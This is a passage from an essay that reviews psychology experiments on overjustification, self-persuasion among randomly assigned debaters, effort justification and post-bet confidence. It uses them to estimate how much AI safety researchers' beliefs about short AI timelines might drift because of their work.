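If people discount behaviour that has an outside cause, then giving them an outside reason to do something they already enjoy should make them conclude that they enjoy it less. Lepper, Greene and Nisbett (1973) tested this *overjustification effect* on 51 nursery-school children who liked drawing with felt-tip pens. Some agreed to draw for a "Good Player" certificate, others received the same certificate as a surprise afterwards, and the rest received nothing. When the pens were back in the classroom one to two weeks later, the children who had drawn for the certificate spent 8.6% of their free-play time with them, compared with 18.1% for those who had been surprised and 16.7% for those who had received nothing.

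The surprise certificate is the most informative part of the design because it shows that receiving a prize does not by itself explain the loss of interest. Both groups of prizewinners received the same certificate, but only those who had expected it could think they had drawn because of it.

Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999) pooled 128 experiments on rewards. Rewards for taking part in a task and rewards for completing it both reduced the time people later chose to spend on it (d = −0.40 and −0.36). Self-reported interest fell much less (d = −0.15 and −0.17). Cameron, Banko and Pierce (2001) judged rewards in general more favourably, but they also found harm when people expected a tangible reward for an interesting task and the reward was only loosely tied to how well they did it. The self-reports are the closer comparison for belief drift because they record what people think. If credences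 have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, as assumed earlier, an effect of 0.15 would be about two points.

A few experiments have looked at opinions directly. Sivacek (1980), in *An Incentive-Aroused Suspicion Analysis of the Overjustification Effect*, starts from Benware and Deci's (1975) finding that rewarding people for advocating a view they already hold can make them hold it less strongly. A researcher paid to write about a scenario she takes seriously is in a similar position, and the effect is the opposite of the common worry that paid advocates talk themselves into their cause. But the finding has more than one explanation. Sivacek proposed that the money makes people suspicious, because they may wonder why anyone would need to pay for the argument. Someone hired in the ordinary way has less reason to wonder. In an earlier thesis, Sivacek had argued that self-perception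 theory was internally inconsistent and that much of the evidence contradicted it.

### When the outside reason is leverage

A researcher may work on a scenario because it would matter most if it were true. This is an outside reason in Bem's sense, because it would lead someone who doubted the scenario to do the same work. While she has this reason in mind, her behaviour should have little effect on her belief. If the reason fades from her mind, her behaviour should again lead her to infer that she believes the scenario.

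The theory can be made more exact with some assumptions. Suppose the researcher has forgotten her original credence in short timelines and tries to recover it from her calendar, which shows that she spends 56% of her time on them, or odds of 5 to 4. She must divide those odds by the leverage she remembers.

| Leverage she remembers | Credence she infers |
|---|---|
| Five times | 20% |
| Three times | 29% |
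| Twice | 38% |
| None | 56% |

Her opinion would therefore drift noticeably even if she still vaguely remembered the reason, that the work was "somewhat more useful" in the short-timelines case. The table assumes she has no internal cues at all, so it shows the largest drift that self-perception could cause at each level.

The experiments reasonably support the idea that an outside reason weakens the inference. But they tested it with coloured lights, payments and certificates, and leverage is a less obvious cause of behaviour than these. People often make too little allowance for a cause even when it is obvious. Jones and Harris (1967) had students read essays about Fidel Castro's Cuba and estimate the writers' true opinions on a scale from 10 to 70. Even when the readers knew the writers had been told which side to take, they rated writers of pro-Castro essays at 44 and writers of anti-Castro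 essays at 23. A researcher knows more about herself than those readers knew about the writers, but her colleagues may not know more about her. They could see what she works on, overestimate her credence in the scenario and then defer to it.

There is also some evidence that attention affects which motives people infer. Wegner and Finstuen (1977) studied observers like Bem's and found that those who concentrated on the person's situation inferred external motives, while those who concentrated on the person inferred internal ones. Seligman, Fazio and Zanna (1980) directed people's attention to their own motives by asking members of dating couples to complete sentences about why they went out with their partner. The sentences were worded to bring out either intrinsic or extrinsic reasons, and those led to think of extrinsic reasons reported being less in love. The wording changed only the reasons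 they had in mind, not the relationship. This is very close to what the leverage prediction requires, although the study measured love rather than a judgement of probability.

The idea that the inference returns once the outside reason fades is mostly extrapolation. The nearest parallel is the *sleeper effect*, in which a message from a distrusted source becomes more persuasive over time as people forget where it came from. Kumkale and Albarracín (2004) found support for it in a meta-analysis, mainly when people learned about the source after reading the message. The researcher works out the leverage before she starts, and that order is less favourable to the effect. In the nursery-school study, the promised certificate was still affecting the children's play a week or more later, which also gives some reason to doubt that outside reasons wear off quickly, though they may do so over years.

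Keeping the reason in mind could also lower a researcher's belief too far. If Benware and Deci's result carries over, a researcher who keeps telling herself that she is only there for the leverage might conclude that she never took the scenario very seriously, and her estimate might fall below 20%. The same reasoning applies to an engineer who builds AI systems and thinks they may be dangerous. "I do it for the salary" should stop the engineer from inferring that the work must be safe as long as the salary seems like the reason, but after ten comfortable years that reason may no longer come to mind.

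An experimenter could easily test this directly by having a random half of a group of researchers write down why they chose the scenario they work on, then asking the whole group how likely they think it is. If researchers overestimate the likelihood because they have forgotten that they chose the scenario for its leverage, those who have just written about leverage should give lower estimates. The writing should have little effect on researchers who look up an old forecast before answering, because they don't need to infer their opinion from their work.

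## Debaters assigned a side at random: self-persuasion among skilled arguers

Self-persuasion fitted the 39-laboratory result better than the other explanations did, but the students in that experiment were novices who wrote for five minutes with nothing at stake. A researcher who defends a scenario in papers, talks and grant applications has more in common with a competitive debater, who argues often and wants to win. Debating tournaments also assign sides at random, which rules out a selection effect.

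The idea that people persuade themselves is older than dissonance theory. Festinger and Carlsmith opened their 1959 article with two experiments by the psychologists Janis and King (1954 and 1956). People who had to improvise a speech for a view they rejected privately moved towards that view, and did so more than people who only heard the speech or read out a prepared one. According to the textbook chapter *Changing our Minds* (1996), Janis and King thought this happened because the speakers searched for new arguments and rehearsed them.

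### Four tournaments

Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, looked for the same effect at four international tournaments. Two took place in Munich and Rotterdam in 2019, and the other two were online during the pandemic, hosted from Amsterdam and London. The 473 debaters came from 58 countries and argued 19 motions. Most were students, and on average they had debated for more than two years.

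In each debate, two teams of two spoke for the motion and two spoke against it. Once the organisers had announced the motion and the sides, the teams had 15 minutes to prepare and could not look anything up. Debaters answered questions at the start of the tournament, after preparing, and after the hour-long debate but before hearing who had won. They knew that sides were assigned at random, so they could not treat their own side as evidence of which case was right. Self-perception should also be weak here, since the random assignment explains why each debater said what she did.

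Schwardmann and colleagues used three measures:

- **Factual beliefs.** Debaters gave the probability that a statement useful to one side was true. For the motion "This house regrets the EU's introduction of the freedom of movement", one statement was that more than 35% of British respondents to a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages for their country in the Schengen area, Europe's zone without passport checks.

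- **Confidence.** Debaters gave the probability that teams supporting the motion would win at least half of the other debates on it that round. Leaving out their own debate kept faith in their own skill from affecting the answer.

- **Gifts.** Debaters divided up to ten euros between a neutral charity and one whose cause matched a side of the motion, such as a group campaigning for free movement.

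The first two measures are probabilities, so they bear directly on belief drift. Debaters could also win money for accurate answers. If *r* is the probability a debater reported, and *R* is 1 if the statement was true and 0 if it was false, her chance of winning the prize was

1 − (R − r)²

A debater who reported 70% would have a 91% chance of the prize if the statement was true and a 51% chance if it was false. If she really thought the odds were even, her chance would average 71%, compared with 75% if she honestly reported 50%, so exaggerating would cost her money on average.

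### What fifteen minutes of preparation did

At the start of the tournament, the debaters who would later argue for and against each motion had almost identical factual beliefs, but those beliefs had diverged after 15 minutes of preparation.

| Gap between the two sides | After preparing | After debating | Gap after preparing, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual beliefs (percentage points) | 7.2 | 5.1 | 0.26 |
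| Confidence (percentage points) | 5.9 | 7.9 | 0.23 |
| Gifts (steps on a nine-step scale) | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The gap in donations after debaters prepared could easily be due to chance. Their probability estimates moved more clearly than their donations, though one might have expected their sympathy for a cause to change first. Schwardmann and colleagues suspect that online debaters rushed the charity question, which came last and was the most complicated. At the two tournaments held in person, donations did shift towards the debater's side.

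The hour of debate did not close the gaps. The confidence gap appears to have grown partly because only the online tournaments measured confidence afterwards, and the gap there was already 6.9 points before the debate. None of the changes during the debate was statistically significant, although a moderate narrowing or widening remains possible. Debaters had been listening to their opponents, since the number of arguments they could list for the other side rose from 2.8 to 3.5 in the online tournaments. The debate also appeared to narrow a political disagreement about facts. After preparing, debaters whose politics matched the motion were 4.6 points more inclined to believe the facts that favoured it, but after the debate the difference was only 1.4 points.

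A gap in beliefs remained after both sides had heard the same debate, and learning cannot justify it. The statements are either true or false, and two groups that differ only by a random draw have no good reason to give them different odds of being true. The gap also lasted at least overnight. It was still 4.1 points on the second day of the online tournaments, according to the online appendix by Schwardmann and colleagues, even though most debaters had argued about other subjects in the meantime.

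The gap is the distance between two opposing sides, so each side may have moved only about half that far from a neutral position. The evidence that both sides moved is weaker. Brunetti, Cameron and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (AER 2022)*, reanalysed the data and confirmed all the main findings, with a gap in factual beliefs of 6.2 points after adjusting for initial answers. But when they compared each side with its own starting point, supporters of the motion had moved 9.3 points towards it, while opponents had not moved away from it.

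This is probably because the later questions differed from the earlier ones and drew higher answers from everyone. Judges at the online tournaments, who argued for neither side, gave the pro-motion answers an average probability of 54.6%. Online supporters averaged 60.5% and opponents 51.5%, so each group differed from the judges in the direction of its assigned side.

### How large the effect is

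Schwardmann and colleagues compared their results with seven earlier laboratory studies, which had an average effect of 0.87 standard deviations. Their own average across the three measures was 0.18, or about 21% of that. This average includes the near-zero result for gifts; the two probability measures alone average about 0.25, or 28% of the laboratory figure. To explain the gap, the researchers suggest that journals may have favoured large effects and that laboratory researchers may have picked topics on which opinions shift easily.

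The gap in factual beliefs varied widely by subject. It was 0.83 standard deviations on whether to use private military companies against terrorism, but −0.28 on whether to seize empty homes during a housing shortage, meaning that debaters leaned slightly away from their assigned side. Estimates for single motions are imprecise, however. Motions with a large gap in factual beliefs did not reliably show a large gap in confidence. The average over 19 motions is therefore a poor guide to any one question, including when AI will be able to replace human experts.

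### Money, experience and forewarning

At the online tournaments, the prize for accuracy was randomly set at five euros for some questions and fifty for others. The larger prize made no detectable difference to factual beliefs. The gap in confidence fell from 9.0 points to about 5.0, but this drop could be due to chance.

The test was weaker than a tenfold increase suggests. Half the gap in factual beliefs is 3.6 percentage points. Under the scoring rule, reporting a probability that far from one's unbiased estimate lowers the chance of winning by an average of 0.036², or about 0.13 percentage points, which is worth roughly six cents when fifty euros are at stake. A funder who misjudges an AI scenario could lose far more, and the experiment does not show how people respond to losses on that scale.

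The gap in factual beliefs was smaller among more experienced debaters (4.1 points, compared with 10.0 among less experienced ones), but the gap in confidence was not (6.2 compared with 5.8). Debaters with more tournament successes showed the same pattern. Experience was not randomly assigned, so veterans may simply know more facts, or people who are easily swayed may give up debating sooner. A forecast about AI depends both on facts about current systems and on a judgement of which overall case is stronger. Practice in arguing both sides might therefore protect a forecaster's factual beliefs but not that judgement.

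Experienced debaters also know that the bias exists, but they still show it. Before each online debate, the judges, who had spent years in the same tournaments, predicted how the two sides would answer. They expected a gap of 10.5 points in factual beliefs and 7.7 in confidence, and the actual gaps were 7.8 and 7.2.

### One-sided search

Schwardmann and colleagues trace part of the effect to how debaters prepare. After 15 minutes, online debaters could list 6.4 arguments on average, about 3.6 for their own side and 2.8 for the other. This imbalance is reasonable when preparing a speech, but it misleads debaters who judge the motion by the arguments they happen to have. Their opponents have a similar surplus for the opposite side, so the surplus reflects the random assignment rather than the strength of the case. On average, debaters did not fully correct for this.

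The search for arguments explains debaters' confidence better than their factual beliefs. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that the share of arguments favouring a debater's own side accounts for 44% of the gap in confidence but only 14% of the gap in factual beliefs, and the second figure is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. These estimates assume that nothing else influences both a debater's arguments and her beliefs, which is hard to check. A debater who has found four reasons to regret free movement will naturally think the case strong, but it is less obvious why she should also revise a factual belief, such as her guess about a survey result.

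Another theory is that people come to believe their case because believers are more convincing. Judges did score debaters slightly higher when their initial opinions matched their assigned side, but the evidence is weak. Eigen and Listokin (2012) found evidence against the theory in *Do Lawyers Really Believe Their Own Hype, and Should They?*, which surveyed students after mock court competitions at four American law schools. The students overwhelmingly thought the law favoured the side they had drawn, and the more overconfident students tended to be worse advocates.

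### Plaintiffs, defendants and law students

Experiments on legal disputes show that the bias is larger when people know their side before reading the evidence. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) had pairs of participants play a motorcyclist and the car driver he was suing for $100,000. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony and guessed how much a real judge had awarded, with a small bonus for a close guess. Half of the pairs learned their roles before reading and half afterwards. The amount by which plaintiffs' guesses exceeded defendants' was about $25,500 larger in pairs who learned their roles first, an effect of 0.93 standard deviations. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* and found the same pattern, but with a smaller effect on these guesses, 0.39 standard deviations.

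In the lecture notes *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, Autor (2006) describes the experiment's hypothesis that people find it easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they have already made. A researcher who studies the evidence on timelines before accepting a post that depends on them should therefore form a more robust estimate than one who does most of the reading afterwards. A journalist who takes up a sceptical column before reading the technical literature risks the same bias.

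*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) also used the lawsuit to test a remedy, asking half of the participants to list the weaknesses of their own case before guessing. This cut the average gap between plaintiffs' and defendants' guesses from $21,783 to $4,676, and the share of pairs who failed to settle fell from 35% to 4%. In earlier work, telling people about the bias had not helped. They expected their opponents to be biased but thought they were immune themselves.

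In *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, Spamann (2020) randomly assigned 391 law students to argue for one side or act as a judge in a mock Supreme Court hearing on insider trading. Afterwards, about 50% of those who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with 20% of those who had argued against it and 40% of the judges. Some students first read a message asking for their opinion as neutral observers, but this had no detectable effect on the gap.

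The students were choosing a winner, and in a close case a small change in a person's credence can flip that choice. The difference of 30 percentage points between them therefore need not mean that their beliefs shifted more than the debaters' did. Spamann also notes that an average can hide differences between people. His result is consistent with 70% of the students having no bias at all. Likewise, if estimates in a laboratory had drifted by a few points on average, most of its researchers could still be unbiased.

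### From 20% to 25%

As an illustration, suppose that credences in short timelines within a field have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, somewhat more than the 15 assumed earlier. A quarter of that is 5 points, which would take the researcher from 20% to 25%. If she still thinks her work does five times as much good under short timelines, her decision weight becomes

0.25 × 5 / (0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 1) = 1.25 / 2 = 62.5%

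It was 56% before. In a forty-hour week, she would give short timelines nearly three extra hours without having learned anything new about them.

This is the high end of what the tournaments imply, because a quarter of a standard deviation separated people who had argued opposite sides. She would move about half as far, to 22.5%, relative to a colleague who had argued neither side, and her decision weight would be 59%. The full 5 points would separate her from an equally well-informed person whose job was to argue that such AI is decades away.

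The shift also depends on what she argues. If her talk is about why AI will replace most experts by 2029, she has to search for evidence on one side, as the debaters did, whereas a talk about what to do if that happens requires her to search for plans. Schwardmann and colleagues speculate that start-up founders talk themselves into overconfidence while pitching to investors. The founder of an AI company who tells investors that its products are safe has a similar task.

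The tournaments cannot show whether repeated advocacy adds up, since debaters moved on to a new motion every round and often had to switch between supporting and opposing. Schwardmann and colleagues leave the effect of long-term persuasion goals as an open question. The answer depends partly on how fast each shift fades. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every talk adds 2.5 points and that 80% of the accumulated shift survives until the next talk. The total then approaches

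2.5 / (1 − 0.8) = 12.5 points

so the researcher's credence would level off at 32.5%. If only half survived, it would level off at 25%. About 80% of the gap in factual beliefs did survive until the second day of the online tournaments, but few researchers give a talk every day. If a fifth of the shift faded each day, only 21% would be left after a week, and weekly talks would never raise her credence by much more than 3 points.

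The sum also depends on the twentieth talk moving her as much as the first. If the cause is one-sided search, later talks should move her less as she runs out of new arguments. The little evidence available points that way. Some of Spamann's students had their roles for five days and others for less than 40 minutes, and the gap between the sides was about the same in both groups. Spamann describes the bias in Eigen and Listokin's competitions as similar, although the typical student there had spent more than 30 hours on the case. But he did not assign preparation time at random, and his estimates are too rough to rule out a sizeable difference. None of these students argued one side for years, as a researcher or columnist may.

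## Painful initiations, hazing and conscription: effort justification

Unlike self-persuasion, effort justification could affect a researcher who never argues for her scenario in public, since low pay, rejected applications and long hours would be enough to trigger it. Psychologists have tested the idea mainly on people joining groups, usually by measuring how much they liked the group.

### An embarrassing test and a dull discussion

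People who go through a harsh initiation often think highly of the group they join. Aronson and Mills (1959), in *The Effect of Severity of Initiation on Liking for a Group*, point out that selection alone could explain this, since only people who badly want to join will put up with it. To rule this out, they recruited 63 college women for discussions about the psychology of sex and randomly assigned them to three ways of joining.

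Women in the severe condition read twelve obscene words and two explicit passages from novels aloud to the experimenter, who said he was watching for signs of embarrassment. Those in the mild condition read five tamer words, such as "virgin" and "petting". The control group joined without a test. The experimenter told every woman who took the test that she had passed. He also said that the current members had joined before the test existed, so that a shared ordeal would not make her feel close to them.

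Each woman then listened through headphones to what she believed was her new group in conversation. It was a recording of three students discussing the sexual behaviour of lower animals, in which they mumbled, contradicted themselves and left sentences unfinished. She rated the discussion and its members on 17 scales from 0 to 15.

| Average rating | No initiation | Mild | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
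| Discussion (out of 135) | 80.2 | 81.8 | 97.6 |
| Members (out of 120) | 89.9 | 89.3 | 97.7 |
| Total (out of 255) | 166.7 | 171.1 | 195.3 |

The two parts for the control group add up to 170.1, so at least one of its published figures is probably wrong, but the difference is too small to matter. The severe and mild groups differed by a d of about 0.7. With only 21 women in each group, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 1.3.

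Random assignment deals with selection, but it cannot show which part of the severe initiation made the difference. Reading obscene passages to a stranger may have aroused the women or made them proud of passing. It may also have made them dread an embarrassing discussion, so a dull one came as a relief. According to Opsincs's master's thesis, *A Reformulation of Cognitive Dissonance as It Applies to the Area of Effort Justification* (1970), which reviews the early experiments, Chapanis and Chapanis raised these alternatives in 1964. The dissonance explanation also requires that the women found the discussion worthless, which Chapanis and Chapanis doubted because even the control group's ratings averaged about 10 out of 15.

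### Electric shocks, with and without a club to join

Gerard and Mathewson (1966), in *The effects of severity of initiation on liking for a group*, tried to rule out the rival explanations. They telephoned 48 women and invited half to join a discussion club about morals on campus and the other half to take part in a psychology experiment. All the women then went through the same procedure, which included a spray of perfume, slides of paintings and three electric shocks. The shocks were strong for half the women and weak for the rest. Only the club recruits believed this was a screening test for membership. Afterwards, everyone heard a recording of a tedious discussion.

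Strong shocks raised the ratings only among the club recruits. If they had simply made whatever followed seem pleasant by comparison, they should have raised the ratings in both groups. This counts against relief and contrast as explanations. Sexual arousal is not a plausible explanation either, since electric shocks are unlikely to cause it.

Pride at having passed is harder to rule out. Gerard and Mathewson told only half of the recruits that they had passed, and those women rated the discussion no higher than the other recruits did and liked the members less. But Opsincs notes that the women who were told nothing may have assumed they had passed, because the experimenter let them go on to listen to the club. The British Psychological Society's *The initiation ceremony experiments* (2015) calls the replication powerful support for the idea that suffering leads to liking, which seems generous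 for an experiment with about 12 women in each combination of recruitment and shock.

Contrast may still explain some cases of apparent effort justification. *Macphail (1987) Revisited* discusses research on the effect in pigeons, which are unlikely to be justifying their effort to themselves. In one experiment, pigeons preferred a coloured light that had followed twenty pecks to one that had followed a single peck, although both led to the same food. Similarly, a researcher may enjoy her first job more because her doctorate was miserable, but this contrast would give her no reason to change her opinion of AI.

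Another explanation is that people treat effort as a sign of quality. Pelled (2023), in *When labor leads to persuasion*, cites this habit as one reason people overvalue furniture they assembled themselves. A woman who had to pass a demanding test might reasonably infer that the club was selective and therefore good. Gerard and Mathewson's comparison does not exclude this, because only the recruits could take the shocks as information about the club. An experimenter could check by asking onlookers to rate the club, much as Bem did with his recording of Bob Downing. If the onlookers also preferred the club with the severe test, inference alone would be enough to explain the result.

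*Counterfinality* offers a different explanation, in which people think an action serves one goal better when it harms another. Humiliation harms a person's self-respect, so she assumes it must be a good way to get into a worthwhile group. If this applied to the safety researcher, her sacrifices would inflate her multiplier but not her credence.

### Later experiments

The effect has not replicated reliably. Kamau (2012), in *What Does Being Initiated Severely Into a Group Do?*, repeated Aronson and Mills's experiment with 70 participants and varied whether they received a reward after the initiation. A severe initiation did not make people identify more with the group, and it had no significant effect on their ratings of the discussion. Among those who received a reward, people who had the mild initiation identified more with the group than people who had the severe one.

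The British Psychological Society's article objects that Kamau's initiation consisted of subtraction problems, which hardly resemble a real ordeal. That is a fair point about hazing, but a less convincing defence of the general theory, which should also apply to tedious mental work. If the participants were split evenly between the severe and mild conditions, Kamau had roughly an 80% chance of detecting an effect size of 0.7, but could easily have missed a smaller effect.

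Opsincs also ran an experiment in which students tracked a moving target for one, five or ten rounds of 45 seconds. Working longer did not lead students to rate the task more highly, but seeing false scores suggesting that they had done well did. Pelled likewise reports that people stop overvaluing the things they build if they fail to finish them. This evidence favours pride over justification, and the two explanations lead to different predictions for researchers. If pride is the cause, hard years should increase a researcher's attachment to her field more when they end in successful papers than when they end in failure. If the cause is a need to justify the effort, failure should increase her attachment more, because it leaves her with more to justify.

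No one appears to have repeated the initiation experiment with hundreds of participants and a plan registered in advance. Until someone does, the early figure of 0.7 is best treated as an upper estimate, because other effects from the same period have shrunk so much when retested.

### Ten weeks in a fraternity

Fraternities haze new members with exhausting exercise, menial work and humiliation, and many members say this brings the group together. Cimino and Thomas (2022), in *Does hazing actually increase group solidarity?*, followed six intakes of one American fraternity through an induction of about ten weeks. In anonymous surveys at five points, the new members rated how harsh the induction was, how much fun it was and, in seven ways, how much solidarity they felt.

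The new members grew closer to one another and to the chapter, but the harshness of the induction explained little of this. In The Daily Texan's *Study finds hazing may not strengthen group solidarity in fraternities* (2022), Cimino says the slight positive relationships between severity and solidarity are "dwarfed" by the relationship between fun and solidarity.

These results weaken the case for effort justification, but the study did not assign hazing at random and it relied on the members' own ratings. Aronson and Mills noted that people can also reduce dissonance by deciding that an initiation was not so bad. A new member who did this would report less harshness and perhaps more fun, so his rationalisation would appear in the data as a link between fun and solidarity. People seem to play down hazing. The British Psychological Society's article cites a survey of more than 11,000 American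 students in which 55% had experienced it, but only a tenth of those thought they had been hazed. Some of the others may have used the word more narrowly than the researchers did.

In *Study of fraternity hazing reveals little connection to group solidarity* (2022), a university press release, Cimino suggests that hazing might instead drive away less committed people, which would raise the group's average enthusiasm without changing anyone's own. Badly paid posts in AI safety could have the same effect. Suppose ten junior researchers put the probability of short timelines at 10% and ten put it at 30%, for an average of 20%. If five of the first ten leave for better jobs, the average rises to 23% although nobody has changed their mind.

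In a later study, *Are Hazing Rituals Fungible?* (2026), Cimino and Thomas surveyed 275 members of three fraternities to test whether members see different but equally unpleasant ordeals as interchangeable. They found some support for this. The surveys did not measure whether hazing makes people like the group. Academics have claimed for a century that hazing increases group cohesion, but Cimino and Thomas describe the rigorous, direct evidence for this as minimal.

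### Soldiers who did not volunteer

Kelly's commentary *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys* combines the hazing research with evidence on failed prophecies and studies of military conscription. The conscription studies are quasi-experiments, which compare otherwise similar people whose exposure to conscription differed because of circumstances the researchers did not control. Kelly concludes that people do not justify coerced or effortful participation by adopting more favourable attitudes, whether they live in democracies or under authoritarian governments.

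The American draft lottery of 1969 created such a comparison by chance, because it set the order of call-up by drawing birth dates. Erikson and Stoker (2011) found that young men with unlucky dates became more opposed to the Vietnam War than those with lucky ones. However, they compared men by their risk of being drafted, and many of those at risk never served. The result is therefore better evidence about self-interest than about how soldiers judge a hardship they have already endured.

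Defenders of effort justification can reply that conscripts did not choose to serve. Aronson and Mills stressed to the women that they could refuse the embarrassing test, and one did. Control also mattered in *Does effort increase or decrease reward valuation?* (2024), which measured the brain's electrical response to rewards. Greater effort increased the response when people felt in control and reduced it when they did not. The reduction fits what Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola (2018) call *effort discounting*, or liking something less because it requires effort. On this view, an unwilling soldier should come to dislike the army, so the conscription studies do not refute the theory.

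This defence doesn't explain why harsh hazing did little for the solidarity of fraternity members, who had chosen to join. Defenders would also have to explain why choice matters for effort when it made no difference to the essay writers in the 39 laboratories.

A better reply may be that suffering makes people value something more only if they go through it to get something they want. The women in Gerard and Mathewson's psychology experiment had agreed to take part, but strong shocks did not make them like the discussion more, because they were not trying to join the club. Most conscripts are not trying to join anything either. A safety researcher usually wanted her career and accepted the hardships that came with it, so the fraternity is a closer comparison for her than the army.

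### From valuing the work to expecting the danger

Even if hardship makes the researcher value her field more, she need not conclude that the danger is likely, since leverage already makes her work worthwhile at a probability of 20%. She might also become attached to a technique she worked hard to learn, without changing her view of when powerful AI will arrive. In an experiment by Knight (1963), which Opsincs describes, students who had worked harder to learn a method for solving puzzles took longer to abandon it when it became inefficient. Pelled considers the same step from valuing to believing in people who put together a persuasive text, and expects that it is easier to make them value the text than to make them agree with it.

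Effort can affect opinions as well as liking, at least in small experiments. Opsincs describes one by Wicklund, Cooper and Linder (1967) with 39 men who supported draft exemptions for students and were expecting to hear a speech against the exemptions. Some had agreed to run on the spot for seven minutes first, and others to sit quietly. Those who expected to run moved further towards the speaker's view, even before they had run or heard the speech. But the experiment measured opinions about what the government should do, not estimates of what would happen.

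Four other experiments from the 1960s directly measured how likely people thought an event was, to test whether preparing for it raised their estimates. The reasoning, which does not involve liking, is that someone who has worked hard to prepare for an event is uncomfortable with the thought that it may never happen, and can reduce the discomfort by expecting it.

Yaryan and Festinger (1961) told students that half of them would take an aptitude test. Some had to memorise 25 symbols and their definitions in preparation, while others only looked over the list and could use it during the test. Those who had memorised it thought they were more likely to be chosen than the others did. But the experimenter had said that he already knew who would take the test, so the students may have taken the extra preparation as a sign that they had been chosen.

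Johnson and Steiner (1965) varied the students' effort and the experimenter's effort separately, and neither changed the students' estimates. But among students who believed the experimenter knew who would be chosen, those who thought he was more concerned about preparing them gave higher estimates. Raban (1965) also found no effect of effort, but the hard work in that study included copying out a passage in Hungarian, which had nothing to do with the test.

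Arrowood and Ross (1966) produced the clearest positive result. They told 110 students that each would take one of two intelligence tests, and that a randomly assigned card, face down on the desk, showed which one. Everyone would first prepare for the test that used symbols, either by memorising the symbols or by reading them over. Both groups understood that half of the participants would take each test. Those who expected to memorise the symbols were nevertheless more likely to think they personally would get the symbols test.

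Opsincs concludes that preparing for an event can make it seem more probable. Two positive results and two null ones are weak support for this, particularly because Arrowood and Ross's students never did the work. Their result should still concern the researcher, because it suggests that people can know the correct odds and fail to apply them to their own case. She might agree that timelines are probably long and still feel that she will see short ones. But she has years of evidence about AI, while the students had only the stated odds, so effort should influence her estimate less.

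The route through liking would probably produce a small shift. Suppose that hardship raises the researcher's regard for her field by the full 0.7 standard deviations of the 1959 experiment. Suppose also, with an invented figure, that each standard deviation of regard raises her credence by 0.2 standard deviations. If credences have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, as assumed earlier, her estimate would rise by

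0.7 × 0.2 × 15 ≈ 2 points

to about 22%. If the true effect on liking is a third as large, it would rise by less than one point.

Her hopes may also work against the shift, because someone who prepares for an AI takeover would much prefer that it never happened, whereas the students had no strong reason to dread an aptitude test. Wishful thinking would lower her estimate of the risk while effort justification raised it. For an engineer who has worked punishing hours to build an AI system, both would favour the belief that it is safe. A commentator who has put up with years of ridicule for doubting the danger would likewise have both motives to think it remote.

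## Racetrack bets and failing investments: confidence after commitment

A racetrack bettor stakes money on an uncertain event. An interviewer can ask how likely the bettor's horse is to win just before or just after the bet, and nothing about the horses changes in between. This is closer to the researcher's situation than rating a dull discussion is, because the bettor is judging what will happen rather than what they like.

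### Before and after the betting window

Knox and Inkster (1968), in *Postdecision Dissonance at Post Time*, interviewed people betting two dollars on a horse to win at a Canadian track, 69 just before they bet and 72 just after. Each person rated their horse's chance of winning on a scale from 1 (slight) to 7 (excellent). The median rating was 3.48 before the bet, roughly a "fair" chance, and 4.81 after it, roughly a "good" one. One man who had given his rating before betting came back from the window and asked the second interviewer to have it raised. Knox and Inkster found a similar difference at a harness-racing track.

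Their explanation was cognitive dissonance. Until a bettor pays, doubts about the horse are useful, because he can still switch to another. Afterwards he is stuck with the ticket, and the doubts only make him uncomfortable.

The difference in confidence could have other explanations, because Knox and Inkster interviewed different people before and after betting and did not assign them at random to the two groups. Some of those interviewed before betting may still have been deciding between two horses, while everyone interviewed afterward had settled on one. The scale is also too vague to convert the medians into percentages, since one bettor might call a 20% chance in a field of eight "good" and another might call it "fair".

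Walker, Arrowood and Younger (1977), in *Postdecision Dissonance at the Fair*, repeated the comparison with people playing games of pure chance at the Canadian National Exhibition, and report strong support for the original finding. Using games of chance rules out the explanation that players learned something useful in the last few seconds. The people interviewed before and after may still have differed in other ways.

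A better test follows the same people through the decision. *The effects of coherence-based reasoning on betting decisions* (Brownstein, 2003) reports three online studies that did this, with 792 usable sets of answers. Participants read racing-form charts for four imaginary horses and rated each one's chance of winning from 1 to 15. They did this once with no mention of a bet, twice more before betting and once afterwards. The horses had new names after the first round so that people would not simply repeat their answers. In the first study, backing the winner earned extra tickets in a $200 lottery.

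Ratings of the chosen horse rose after the bet in all three studies, as Knox and Inkster would have predicted. But the ratings had also been rising before the bet, even among participants who did not know they would be asked to bet, which dissonance theory does not predict. Brownstein's explanation is that the longer a person thinks about a horse, the more the facts in its favour and a high estimate of its chances reinforce each other, whether or not the person has committed to anything.

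People may simply bet on the horse they have come to favour, which would explain much of the same evidence. In the third study, among participants competing for lottery tickets, 43% gave their eventual choice the highest rating at the start. This rose to 49% and then 62% before the bet, and reached 80% after it. Many participants evidently changed favourites, some of them at the last moment. Their ratings of the chosen horse would rise even if placing the bet had no effect on them.

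The ratings of the other horses also barely changed in the first two studies. One horse's chance of winning cannot rise unless another's falls, so the participants were probably expressing some enthusiasm as well as estimating probability.

Brownstein reports that experienced bettors, who had bet on at least 20 races and considered themselves knowledgeable, raised their chosen horse's rating more than novices did. But the statistics given for this compare the overall gap between the chosen horse and the others, not how much that gap grew. Experienced bettors may just have found it easier to tell the horses apart. Ratings did rise in both groups, so experience did not prevent the effect.

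Confidence does not always rise after a person has taken a side. Voters generally expect the candidates they support to win, but *Voter optimism wanes in run-up to election day* (2013) found that this optimism faded as the vote on a ballot initiative approached. Bad polls or a wish to avoid disappointment could explain the decline. Someone who has forecast powerful AI by a certain year might become more cautious as that year approaches, for similar reasons.

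### A rise without a change of mind

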